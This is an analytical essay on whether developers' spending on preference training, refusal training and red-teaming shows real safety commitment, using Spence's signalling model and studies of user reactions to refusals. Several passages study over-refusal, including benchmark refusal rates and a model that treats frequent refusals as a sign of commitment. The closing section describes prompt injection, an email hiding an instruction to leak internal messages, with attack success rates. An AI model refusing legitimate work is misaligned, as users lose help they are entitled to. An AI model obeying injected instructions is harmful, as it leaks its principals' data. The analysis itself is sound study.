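# Safety spending that pays for itself, and what it reveals about AI developers' motives

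## Why a cost that pays for itself says little about motive

AI safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer puts into keeping its AI systems from doing harm. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, pay testers to look for weaknesses before a release, filter what users type and what the models produce, and employ researchers to study why models behave as they do. Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a good deal about this work and point to it when asked how seriously they take the risks of their technology.

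Much of the same work also brings in money. A bank will not want a chatbot that insults its customers, and a chatbot that helps a user commit a crime can land its maker in court. A company that cared only about profit would therefore pay for some of these measures too, perhaps most of them, so an outsider cannot tell why a company spends money on safety from the size of its safety budget alone.

In simplified terms, a safety-committed developer would give up some profit to make its systems safer, while a profit-seeking developer spends on safety only as far as the spending raises its profit. Real companies employ people of both dispositions and probably sit somewhere in between. The two kinds of developer may behave identically on ordinary days, but they act differently when safety and profit conflict, such as when a model has failed an important test and a competitor is about to release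 its own. A regulator, a customer or an engineer choosing an employer therefore has reason to ask which kind a company is closer to.

Outsiders also can't easily check a developer's motives directly. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, gives two reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system has harmful and harmless uses, and the information that would settle the matter may expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements. His question is a little wider than motive, since he considers whether a developer or its system is a significant danger to third parties, by accident or by design. Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed that a maker's claims can be hard to verify even for cars, a much narrower technology. Outsiders therefore have to rely on signals, which are observable actions from which they infer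 something they cannot see.

### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyzes this kind of inference in hiring. Employers cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, so they judge by what they can see, such as education. Applicants know this and choose how much education to get by comparing the wage it will bring with what it costs them.

In Spence's numerical example, members of Group I produce 1 and members of Group II produce 2. A quantity y of education costs y for someone in Group I and y/2 for someone in Group II. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. An applicant from Group I nets 2 − y* by meeting the requirement and 1 otherwise, so they won't get the education if y* is above 1. An applicant from Group II nets 2 − y*/2 by meeting it, which is worthwhile if y* is below 2. If the requirement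 is between 1 and 2, therefore, everyone in Group II meets it and no one in Group I does, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything useful.

The sorting depends on the signal costing less for more productive applicants, which Spence called the critical assumption. If the cost were the same for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence counted time and psychic costs as well as money.

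A footnote in the same article bears directly on safety spending. Spence noted that education may bring other returns, such as enjoyment or status, and that these belong on the wage side of the applicant's calculation. Suppose, in his example, that reaching the required level is worth an extra 0.8 to everyone in both groups, purely for the pleasure of it. Someone in Group I who reaches it now ends up with 2.8 − y* and will get the education whenever y* is below 1.8. Both groups now meet a requirement of 1.5, which used to separate them perfectly, so the employer can no longer tell them apart by their diplomas, even though education costs the same as before.

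Two features of Spence's job market do not apply to AI developers. Spence's employers learn after hiring how productive people are, and correct any mistaken belief about what a diploma means. People who watch AI developers can seldom correct their beliefs this way, because motive becomes visible only when safety costs developers profit, so a mistaken reading of safety spending can last for years. Spence also wrote about sellers who come to market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas AI developers are few and always in public view. A good reputation is worth money to them, and any model of their spending has to include that money.

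### The model

Suppose a safety measure costs c and brings a commercial return r through extra sales, better prices, avoided liability or lower costs. This return does not depend on what anyone infers about the developer's motive. The net cost is c − r. The developer also gets a reputational return, because recruits, regulators and some customers treat it better if they think it is committed. That return is R multiplied by the belief, which is the probability outsiders assign to the developer being committed. A committed developer also values the added safety in itself, at v, whereas a profit-seeker does not.

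The gain from spending is then

- for a profit-seeking developer: r − c + R × belief
- for a safety-committed developer: r − c + R × belief + v

The two lines differ only in v, which makes the measure less costly, in Spence's broad sense, for one type than for the other. A developer that does not spend earns R times the probability that outsiders assign to a non-spender being committed. We assume this probability is zero because committed developers always have the stronger reason to spend.

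In a numerical example, c = 100, R = 30 and v = 90. Outsiders start with a prior belief of 0.3 that a developer is committed, so they expect thirty of every hundred developers to be committed and seventy to be profit-seeking.

If the commercial return is 105, the measure makes a profit of 5 even without any gain in reputation. Both types of developer therefore buy it, which economists call pooling. Because everyone spends, outsiders' belief about any one spender stays at 0.3.

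At a return of 80, the net cost is 20. If all seventy profit-seekers spent, outsiders would put the chance that any given spender was committed at 0.3, and each profit-seeker would gain only 9 in reputation, less than the net cost. If none of them spent, outsiders would be certain that every spender was committed, reputation would be worth the full 30, and any profit-seeker could gain 10 by spending. The only stable outcome is for fifteen of the seventy, about 21%, to spend. Outsiders then see forty-five spenders, of whom thirty are committed, so they put the chance at two thirds. At that level reputation is worth exactly 20, and a profit-seeker is indifferent between spending and abstaining.

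A return of 60 leaves a net cost of 40. Even complete trust is worth only 30, so no profit-seeker will spend. Committed developers still will, because they also count the 90. An outsider who sees a developer spend can therefore be sure that it is committed.

| Commercial return | Net cost | Profit-seekers who spend | Belief about a spender | Reputational return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | −5 | all | 0.3 | 9 |
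| 80 | 20 | about 21% | two thirds | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | none | 1 | 30 |

The developer spends 100 in every row, so the differences in what outsiders learn about its motives come entirely from the amount it does not recover.

In the model, the types pool as long as the net cost is no more than 9 (the prior of 0.3 times 30) and separate once it reaches 30. Committed developers keep spending until it reaches 120, which is v plus R. So a measure can lose money commercially and still be uninformative about motive. At a return of 95, for example, the developer loses 5, but a profit-seeker recovers that through reputation even when all its competitors do the same.

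Raising the reward for a good reputation makes it harder to infer motive from spending. If R is 50 instead of 30 and the return is again 60, the net cost of 40 no longer deters all profit-seekers. About 11% of them now imitate, and the belief that a spender is sincere drops from certainty to 0.8. Customers and regulators who reward visibly careful developers may well get more safety, but they will also find it harder to tell which developers are sincere.

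Safety spending that pays for itself can still be sincere. When committed and uncommitted developers both spend, the committed ones do so for the reasons they give in public, but outsiders can't identify them from the spending. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, also warns against inferring a company's intention directly from its signal, since the company may not particularly intend to signal anything. Spence likewise allowed that students may not think of themselves as signalling when they enrol.

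### Rewards and the look of a good deed

The last column of the table shows that as a committed developer's commercial return rises from 60 to 105, its reputational return falls from 30 to 9. The reputational loss of 21 cancels nearly half of the commercial gain of 45.

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) presents a general theory of this effect. In its model, people differ in how altruistic and how greedy they are, and they care what others (or they themselves) think of them. Paying them for a good deed creates doubt about why they did it, so the deed becomes weaker evidence of good character, which offsets part of the payment's incentive. The offset can be larger than the incentive, in which case people do less good when paid. The worked example above shows only the milder version, because its committed developers value safety at 90 and would spend with or without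 approval. The stronger version requires people who do good mainly for approval.

Bénabou and Tirole also distinguish cases where the main reputational concern is earning honour from those where it is avoiding stigma. With a return of 60, only three developers in ten spend, and spending brings honour. With a return of 105, everybody spends, so spending does not improve a developer's reputation, but abstaining would harm it. Outsiders can then learn more from the absence of a safety measure than from its presence. Even so, a developer without the measure might be careless, or might sell to customers who do not pay for it.

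Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested the idea in the laboratory in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Participants earned donations for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys on a keyboard, and some also earned money for themselves. Some worked in private, while others knew that people would learn what they had done. The personal payment raised effort in private but had little or no effect in public. This result would be expected if people work partly for their image and pay harms that image, since the harm can only occur when others are watching.

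Pressing keys for a few minutes for small sums is very different from setting a corporate budget, and a company, unlike a student in a laboratory, answers to shareholders. The experiment supports only the part of the argument about individuals, who do seem to expect observers to discount a good deed when the doer is paid for it, and who adjust their behavior accordingly. It doesn't show whether the public discounts corporate safety spending by anything like the right amount.

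### How much a developer spends

So far the choice has been whether to buy the measure. Developers also decide how much to spend, and one that spends twice as much as another does not necessarily care more about safety.

Suppose a developer that spends s on safety gets a commercial return of 20√s, so that each further unit brings in less than the one before. A profit-seeker maximises 20√s − s, so it spends 100, for a return of 200 and a profit of 100. A committed developer in the same market also values safety for its own sake, at 10√s, so it maximises 30√s − s and spends 225.

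The committed developer spends 225, more than double the profit-seeker's budget of 100. But that spending returns 300, so the developer still makes a profit of 75. It has given up only 25, one ninth of what it spent, because customers returned 100 of the additional 125.

Profit in this market equals 100 − (√s − 10)², where s is the safety budget. Profit is highest at a budget of 100, and it falls slowly at first as √s moves away from 10, because the loss grows with the square of the difference. A developer that raises its budget from 100 to 121 spends 21% more and loses 1% of its profit. It would have to spend 400 to give up all of its profit. A moderately generous safety budget therefore costs a developer little, which is good for safety but makes it hard to infer motive from the budget.

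A second profit-seeker might sell to customers who care more about safety, so that its commercial return is 30√s. It maximises its profit, 30√s − s, by spending 225, the same as the committed developer. It earns a profit of 225 and sacrifices nothing. An outsider who does not know the returns cannot tell the two apart, however precisely they report their spending. In practice the returns are harder to find out than the spending, because companies announce safety budgets but have little reason to publish how many contracts they won as a result.

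When outsiders do know the returns, a committed developer can show that it is committed at little cost. Suppose the reputational reward of 30 is restored and a budget of 225 would convince everyone. A profit-seeker in the first market would then copy that budget, giving up 25 to earn 30. At a budget of 240, copying costs slightly more than 30 and is no longer worthwhile. The committed developer loses only about a quarter of one unit by moving from 225 to 240, after counting the value it places on the added safety. The obstacle is therefore mostly that outsiders lack information about the returns. A committed developer that wants to be believed has a reason to disclose what its safety work earns, in addition to the usual disclosure of what the work costs.

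### When the cost falls, and on whom

Political scientists have applied Spence's idea to threats and promises between states, and they sort costly signals by how the sender pays. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four mechanisms by whether the sender pays now or later and whether the payment depends on what the sender does next. The sender pays sunk costs immediately and can't recover them, whatever it does next. A sender that ties its hands pays later, and only if it breaks its word. With installment costs, the sender pays later whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base. The sender pays reducible costs at the start but can offset them later if it does what it said it would.

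The last of these seems to contradict everything above. Quek describes three ways in which a state that threatens war can recoup its spending by fighting. It may have bought weapons that it would have needed anyway, and so paid part of the war's cost in advance. It may have built shelters, which reduce the harm a war would do to its own people. Or its government may have raised unpopular taxes for defence, and a war would make that decision look wise.

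Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z left a disputed territory, and that sending the threat involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. For sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at the low cost and 4.27 at the high cost. The difference between no cost and low cost could easily be chance. The ratings for tied hands and installment costs followed the same pattern, with no gain from the low cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

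So at the low level, a cost that the sender could recover in full persuaded people better than one it could never recover. The condition attached to the refund explains why. Quek's respondents read that X would get its money back only if it carried out the threat, so a bluffing X would lose it. Most commercial returns on safety come with no such condition. Customers who like a well-behaved chatbot pay for it this year, and the developer keeps that money even if it later releases a dangerous model against its own advice.

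A second difference is that the respondents judged what X would do, but were not asked why X would do it. A reducible cost can make a promise believable by changing the sender's incentives. Even a developer that cares only about profit will use safety tools it has already bought if using them is the only way to recover their cost. That may satisfy an outsider who cares only about conduct, but one who wants to predict conduct in situations the tools don't cover still lacks information about the developer's motives.

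*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the main attempt to apply the four mechanisms to AI. It is mostly about how governments can avoid misreading one another, but one of its three case studies covers companies' release of large language models.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples for AI from CSET |
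|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, if it breaks its word | public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | now, in any event | large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Installment costs | later, in any event | sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | now, with a possible offset later | more interpretable models; work on standards; alternative design principles |

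The scheme is a good way to break a signal into its parts. Quek stresses that real signals are usually mixtures and recommends looking at each component, and CSET's discussion of companies includes Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude in 2022, which the brief treats as an installment cost. But the scheme sorts costs by timing and by condition, and a company can recoup any of the four kinds in the ordinary course of business. A testing facility, for example, is a sunk cost once the developer has built it, but it may then help to sell every model tested there. CSET notes that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. Because companies exist to earn back what they spend, that remark deserves much more weight in their case than the brief's summary gives it.

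Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, comes closer to the needed test. He studies how states convince others of their good intentions, and argues that a signal is more credible the greater its net cost to a dishonest sender. A signal that benefits honest and dishonest senders alike loses its credibility. An honest sender therefore need not lose anything by sending a credible signal. For example, a developer might agree to pay a heavy penalty if it releases a model without the promised tests. It gives up nothing if it meant to run the tests anyway, because the penalty deters only a developer that had planned to skip them.

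Signals that well-meaning senders can give without sacrifice are scarce. Yoder finds that familiar gestures of reassurance between states, such as arms reductions, tend to burden well-meaning senders too, so these senders hold back or settle for weak gestures that ill-meaning ones can copy. Rosenstock describes a similar problem for AI companies, whose easy signals require no real change in behaviour, while more demanding ones may be incompatible with competitive success. She calls the underlying property fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. Statements of ethical commitment are easy to fake, and in her view they cannot work as signals of ethical intent on their own, since that would require a robust connection with what the companies actually do.

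Whether safety work can be faked and whether it has a net cost are separate questions. A developer could publish a report on a safety test it never ran, and an auditor can catch that. But a developer could also run the test honestly and thoroughly only because its largest customer demanded one, and even the most careful audit of that test would not show why the developer ran it.

Yoder raises another difficulty that applies well to AI developers. A receiver often cannot tell which issue a friendly act is about, and so cannot tell whether the sender agrees with the receiver on the issues that matter most. "Safety" covers both whether a chatbot is polite and whether it helps someone build a weapon. The model above has a single v, but a developer could place a high value on avoiding one hazard and hardly any on avoiding another, so the money it gives up to avoid the first is weak evidence of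 how much it values avoiding the second.

### Spending from before anyone knew it would pay

A defender of the developers can object that this reasoning relies on hindsight. Some safety work now sells products, but the people who first paid for it could not have known that it would. If they expected to lose the money, the later profit does not make their decision a commercial one.

The objection is right, and the model accommodates it because r is the return the developer expected when it decided. Suppose a measure costing 100 had a one-in-four chance of returning 160 and otherwise returned nothing. The expected return was 40 and the expected net cost was 60, twice what a profit-seeker could hope to recover in reputation, so only committed developers would have gone ahead. If the measure then returns 160, the developer gains 60, and a critic who looks only at that gain will dismiss a strong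 signal of commitment as ordinary business. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a loss as a sign of commitment. If a developer spends 100 on safety expecting to get back 105 but gets only 40, its loss of 60 is evidence of a bad forecast.

Expectations are private, and the developers most inclined to spend early include those that were most optimistic about the market. Suppose that one profit-seeker in ten had privately put the odds of success at seven in ten. Its expected return was 112, so it spent for gain. The probability that an early spender is not a profit-seeker is then 0.81 instead of 1. If three in ten profit-seekers were that optimistic, it is 0.59. That is still about twice the prior, so early spending keeps a good part of its value as evidence even under fairly unfavorable assumptions. This applies only to the early decision. Once the return is common knowledge,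 a profit-seeker would renew the budget too, so continuing to spend adds no evidence about the developer's motive.

Expected returns also include more than sales. Yoder points out that a rising state cooperates while it is weak because stronger states constrain it, so its early behavior may be a poor guide to its later behavior. A young AI company is in a similar position if it depends on funders, recruits and officials who care about safety. Its safety work may have brought in no customers and still have been worth the money because it attracted staff and goodwill.

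Even a clear early signal of a developer's motives becomes less reliable over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Quek's four costs to the question of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI. One of the main difficulties they identify is what they call the type shift problem. Signalling models normally assume that the sender's type is fixed, but the people who decide for a country change, and so do the aims of those who stay. The same holds for companies, where founders leave and new investors arrive. If a committed developer had a one in ten chance each year of turning into a profit-seeking one, an outsider who was certain of its commitment at the start should be only 59% confident of it after five years. The one in ten figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. Patell and Guest add that incentives can change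 as well as intentions, because a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to an actor that powerful AI has made far richer.

To use early spending as evidence, an outsider needs the company's budgets and forecasts from the time, its internal arguments about whether the work would ever earn anything, and the choices of competitors who had the same information. The competitors' choices are probably the most useful because they are public. If several companies looked at the same measure and only one paid for it, that company either valued safety more or saw a market the others had missed. Its forecasts from the period are the natural place to find out which.

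## Refusal and preference training

The most widespread safety measure is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Nearly every commercial chatbot goes through some version of it. Researchers worried about the dangers of AI did much of the early work on this training, which also made the models far better products.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

A raw language model has learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, so it continues a request instead of carrying it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. Those requests could plausibly come next on a page of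 writing exercises, but they are useless to someone who wants the story.

Their own model, InstructGPT, wrote the story. It started as GPT-3 and went through three further steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.
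2. **Preference ratings.** For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

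If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B) in the second step, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%.

The third step trains the assistant to maximize r − β log(π/π₀), where r is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability the assistant now gives that answer, π₀ is the probability the imitating model from the first step would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from that earlier model. The reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, so without the penalty the assistant could drift towards odd answers that happen to score well.

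The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It trains the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer, whether that is a refusal to plan a bank robbery or a good plan for one, so nothing in it is specific to safety.

### What the training cost and what it returned

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare the models' answers. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

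Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, plus 4.9 for the supervised model of the first step, which together is 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs a million billion operations a second.) The 1.8% excludes the contractors' pay and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues put the total including these at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

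"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concluded that, for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a larger model. The paper's smallest trained model had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so it was also much cheaper to run. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors checked, among other things, whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. A profit-seeking developer who read the paper in 2022 would have had a commercial reason to hire contractors for this training.

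The gains in safety were more mixed. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request it was no better. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

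### The alignment tax

Researchers had worried that making a model better behaved would make it less capable. The alignment tax is this loss of performance, along with any extra money or time that alignment takes. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid it because a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models.

After the reinforcement learning step, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into that step closed most of the gap, but the model still lagged on translation and on two of the reading tests.

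Anthropic's researchers reported a more favorable result for large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefits of modest interventions grew with a model's size and did not compromise the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then tested RLHF on models of different sizes. Small models performed much worse after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on test questions without worked examples, and no worse on questions with them. The same training also made models that already specialized in code better at programming.

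A negative tax means the training is worth paying for because of its effect on performance alone. Bai and colleagues saw "little reason to deploy" models without it. But they tested knowledge and skill, which could not measure the business lost when a model refuses a request and the customer goes elsewhere.

### Safety work or product development?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and led the team for part of that time. He also coauthored the InstructGPT paper. By early 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, some people in the AI safety community thought his work had mainly helped companies sell AI and so hastened the dangers it was meant to prevent.

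Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended this research on two main grounds. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. He also argued that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, need the same methods for learning from human ratings. He thought that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, since training on demonstrations worked nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted it without him.

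Commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought it had removed a bottleneck to commercialization, because earlier chatbots had failed largely by saying controversial things. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational product that anyone could easily try, released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

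They came closer once they compared definitions. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5% on that measure. They still disagreed about whether a cheaper method would have done as well as RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought was economically unviable because of its hostile replies. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, that would suggest demonstrations alone were a poor substitute. But the claim that it did so was an outsider's guess, so the example is weak.

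Christiano and Habryka argue mostly about the consequences of the work, and either could be right about those without settling why anyone did it. But some of what they said bears on motive. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. Habryka observed that by the time of ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF pipeline, and many of the same people worked there. If a large return had been obvious in 2018, competitors should have been pursuing it. So the early work is decent evidence that the people who did it cared about something besides sales. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which employed them and may have had its own reasons for letting them do the work. The InstructGPT results made the return public in 2022, so outsiders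 can infer almost nothing about motive from later spending on preference training.

### Refusals have to be trained separately

Refusals did not contribute to InstructGPT's commercial success. During training, contractors put helpfulness first even when a request might be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work because training a model to refuse required difficult design decisions. The finished model usually followed harmful instructions.

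Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harmfulness. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke it into harmful behavior and picked the more harmful answer, so that the researchers could train against it. The two aims conflicted, and a reward model trained mainly on one set of judgments did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Training on both sets produced an assistant that was helpful and much less harmful, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

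A developer can therefore spend different amounts on the two parts. Training a model to follow instructions clearly helps to sell it, while training it to refuse may or may not, depending on how users respond to refusals.

### How users react to a refusal

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Pasch trained a classifier to find refusals and separate ethical ones from technical ones, such as those due to a lack of current data. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for ordinary answers, and also did worse than technical refusals. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

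Voters give up nothing by voting, though, and those who vote on risky requests may be unusual. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at behavior instead, using logs of real conversations with 15 models. Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes grant a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment and measured whether users wrote again after the first reply.

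He got 13 precise estimates, each for one model on one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for what users had asked mattered a great deal. For one model, it shrank the gap from 21 points to 3, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does.

A refusal by the original GPT-4 of March 2023 lowered the share of conversations that continued by 17.4 points. The drop was 9.8 points for the January 2024 version and close to zero for GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI may have learned to refuse in ways that annoy people less, but the mix of users also affects these figures. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and only 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky requests. Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products, since the logs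 come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. He also measured only whether a conversation continued, not whether the user kept a subscription.

Users mind some refusals much less than others. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Flat refusals drew the worst reactions. Partial compliance, where the model gives general information without actionable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half. The user's actual intentions made almost no difference. A profit-seeking developer would therefore train its model to give safe partial answers, and in many cases a developer committed to safety would want the same.

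Refusals can still send business to competitors. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used the same kind of votes to estimate how people choose between models that might refuse their requests. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. This is the best sign that the big developers lose some business by refusing. It does not show a net cost, because the estimates leave out what refusals save a company in lawsuits and bad press. Some customers, such as banks, may also prefer a model that refuses risky requests.

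The sales channel seems to matter too. *Dual Standards* (2026) compared how ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, handled sensitive statements on their websites and through their APIs, the connections that let other companies build products on a model. Both moderated more on the websites. Brand protection could explain this, since a developer's name appears next to every answer on its own website. But a developer committed to safety might do the same, because it knows less about members of the public, some of them children, than about business customers with their own filters.

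### Needless refusals

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to avoid the word "kill" may refuse to answer it.

Researchers have built large tests for unnecessary refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two of them: XSTest, with 250 safe prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are benign. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six recent models on a collection of such tests and found that they scored close to the maximum on the older ones.

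A profit motive would produce that progress, since needless refusals annoy customers and protect nobody. The fix can be simple. The method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards the model both for not refusing harmless prompts and for giving helpful answers.

Some models still refuse legitimate requests from professional users. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested many models on the same biological research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate requests. These users are likely to pay well, so losing their business may look like a sacrifice for safety.

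Some refusals may be an unintended result of training. Developers increasingly use AI systems instead of human raters, and Pasch (2025) found in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* that AI judges rate ethical refusals significantly higher than human users do. A developer that relies on AI judges could therefore train a model that refuses more often than the developer or its customers want.

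### Which refusals a profit-seeker would skip

Suppose a request looks suspicious, and p is the probability that the user means harm. Answering earns the developer 1 if the user is innocent and loses it 9 on average if the user is malicious, through legal trouble and bad publicity. The expected gain from answering is 1 − p and the expected loss is 9p, so a profit-seeking developer refuses when p is above 10%. A committed developer also counts the harm to other people as a further loss of 90, which raises the expected loss to 99p, so it refuses when p is above 1%.

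Both developers refuse an open request for help with a robbery and answer the question about Python. They differ only when the chance of harm is between 1% and 10%. In that range, at least 90 of every 100 people refused are innocent, so the refusals that could show a developer's commitment to safety look like over-refusal to nearly everyone who receives them.

A high rate of needless refusals is still poor evidence of commitment, because bad training can also cause them. Checking whether refusals rise with the danger of the request helps separate the two explanations. In *RefusalBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones. A developer deliberately giving up sales for safety would want the model to refuse borderline prompts more often than benign ones, so at least part of this loss seems to come from poorly targeted refusals.

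The gap between the two developers also depends on who is harmed. A profit-seeker has its own reasons to protect its users, including those in distress, because they can sue or complain to the press. It has much less reason to refuse when the victims are strangers who will never learn that a chatbot was involved, as with a well-written scam or propaganda. Some developers run separate classifiers to guard against help with biological weapons, which could do enormous harm to strangers, but many legitimate users are willing to pay for related help.

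The profit motive alone would lead a developer to pay for all three steps of preference training. The developer would train its model to refuse requests that could embarrass the company or land it in court, train it to prefer partial answers to flat refusals, and work hard to remove needless refusals. These steps account for most of what developers visibly do. The stricter refusals of proprietary models may go beyond what profit would justify, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing what the companies expected those refusals to cost and save.

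## Red-teaming and resistance to hijacked instructions

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave so its developer can find the weaknesses before others exploit them. Biologists may check what a language model knows about pathogens, hackers may look for wording that gets past its refusals, and other AI systems may try thousands of attacks. Developers report the results in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. How much of this work pays for itself depends largely on whom the model's failures harm.

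### Testing for dangerous knowledge

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to attempt hard scientific tasks with the model's help. The blogger Zvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel weapons.

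Most victims of a weapon would not be Anthropic's customers, so those customers have little reason to pay for this test. The test still has some commercial value, because the developer learns what its model can do and a drug company might see the same results as a reason to use it.

### Instructions hidden in an email

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email, browse the web or run code. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, and the agent obeys it as if its user had given it. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the example of an agent summarizing an email that contains a hidden instruction to send recent internal messages to an outsider. An attacker who plants one such instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page.

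When an agent obeys a hostile instruction, the company that gave it access to its files bears the loss. Suppose a company's agent meets 1,000 such instructions a year, and each one it obeys costs the company $10,000. The expected annual loss is $310,000 if the agent obeys 3.1% of them and $20,000 if it obeys 0.2%. The company would therefore pay up to $290,000 a year more for the second agent, whatever it thought of the developer's motives. The number of attacks and the cost of each are invented, but the rates are real. Anthropic reported single-attempt rates of 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% for its own Opus 5. Rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because the testers had picked attacks that worked on several models.

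Resistance to prompt injection protects the customer, unlike a refusal to write a scam, so customers have good reason to ask about it before signing a contract.

### Resistance rates as advertising

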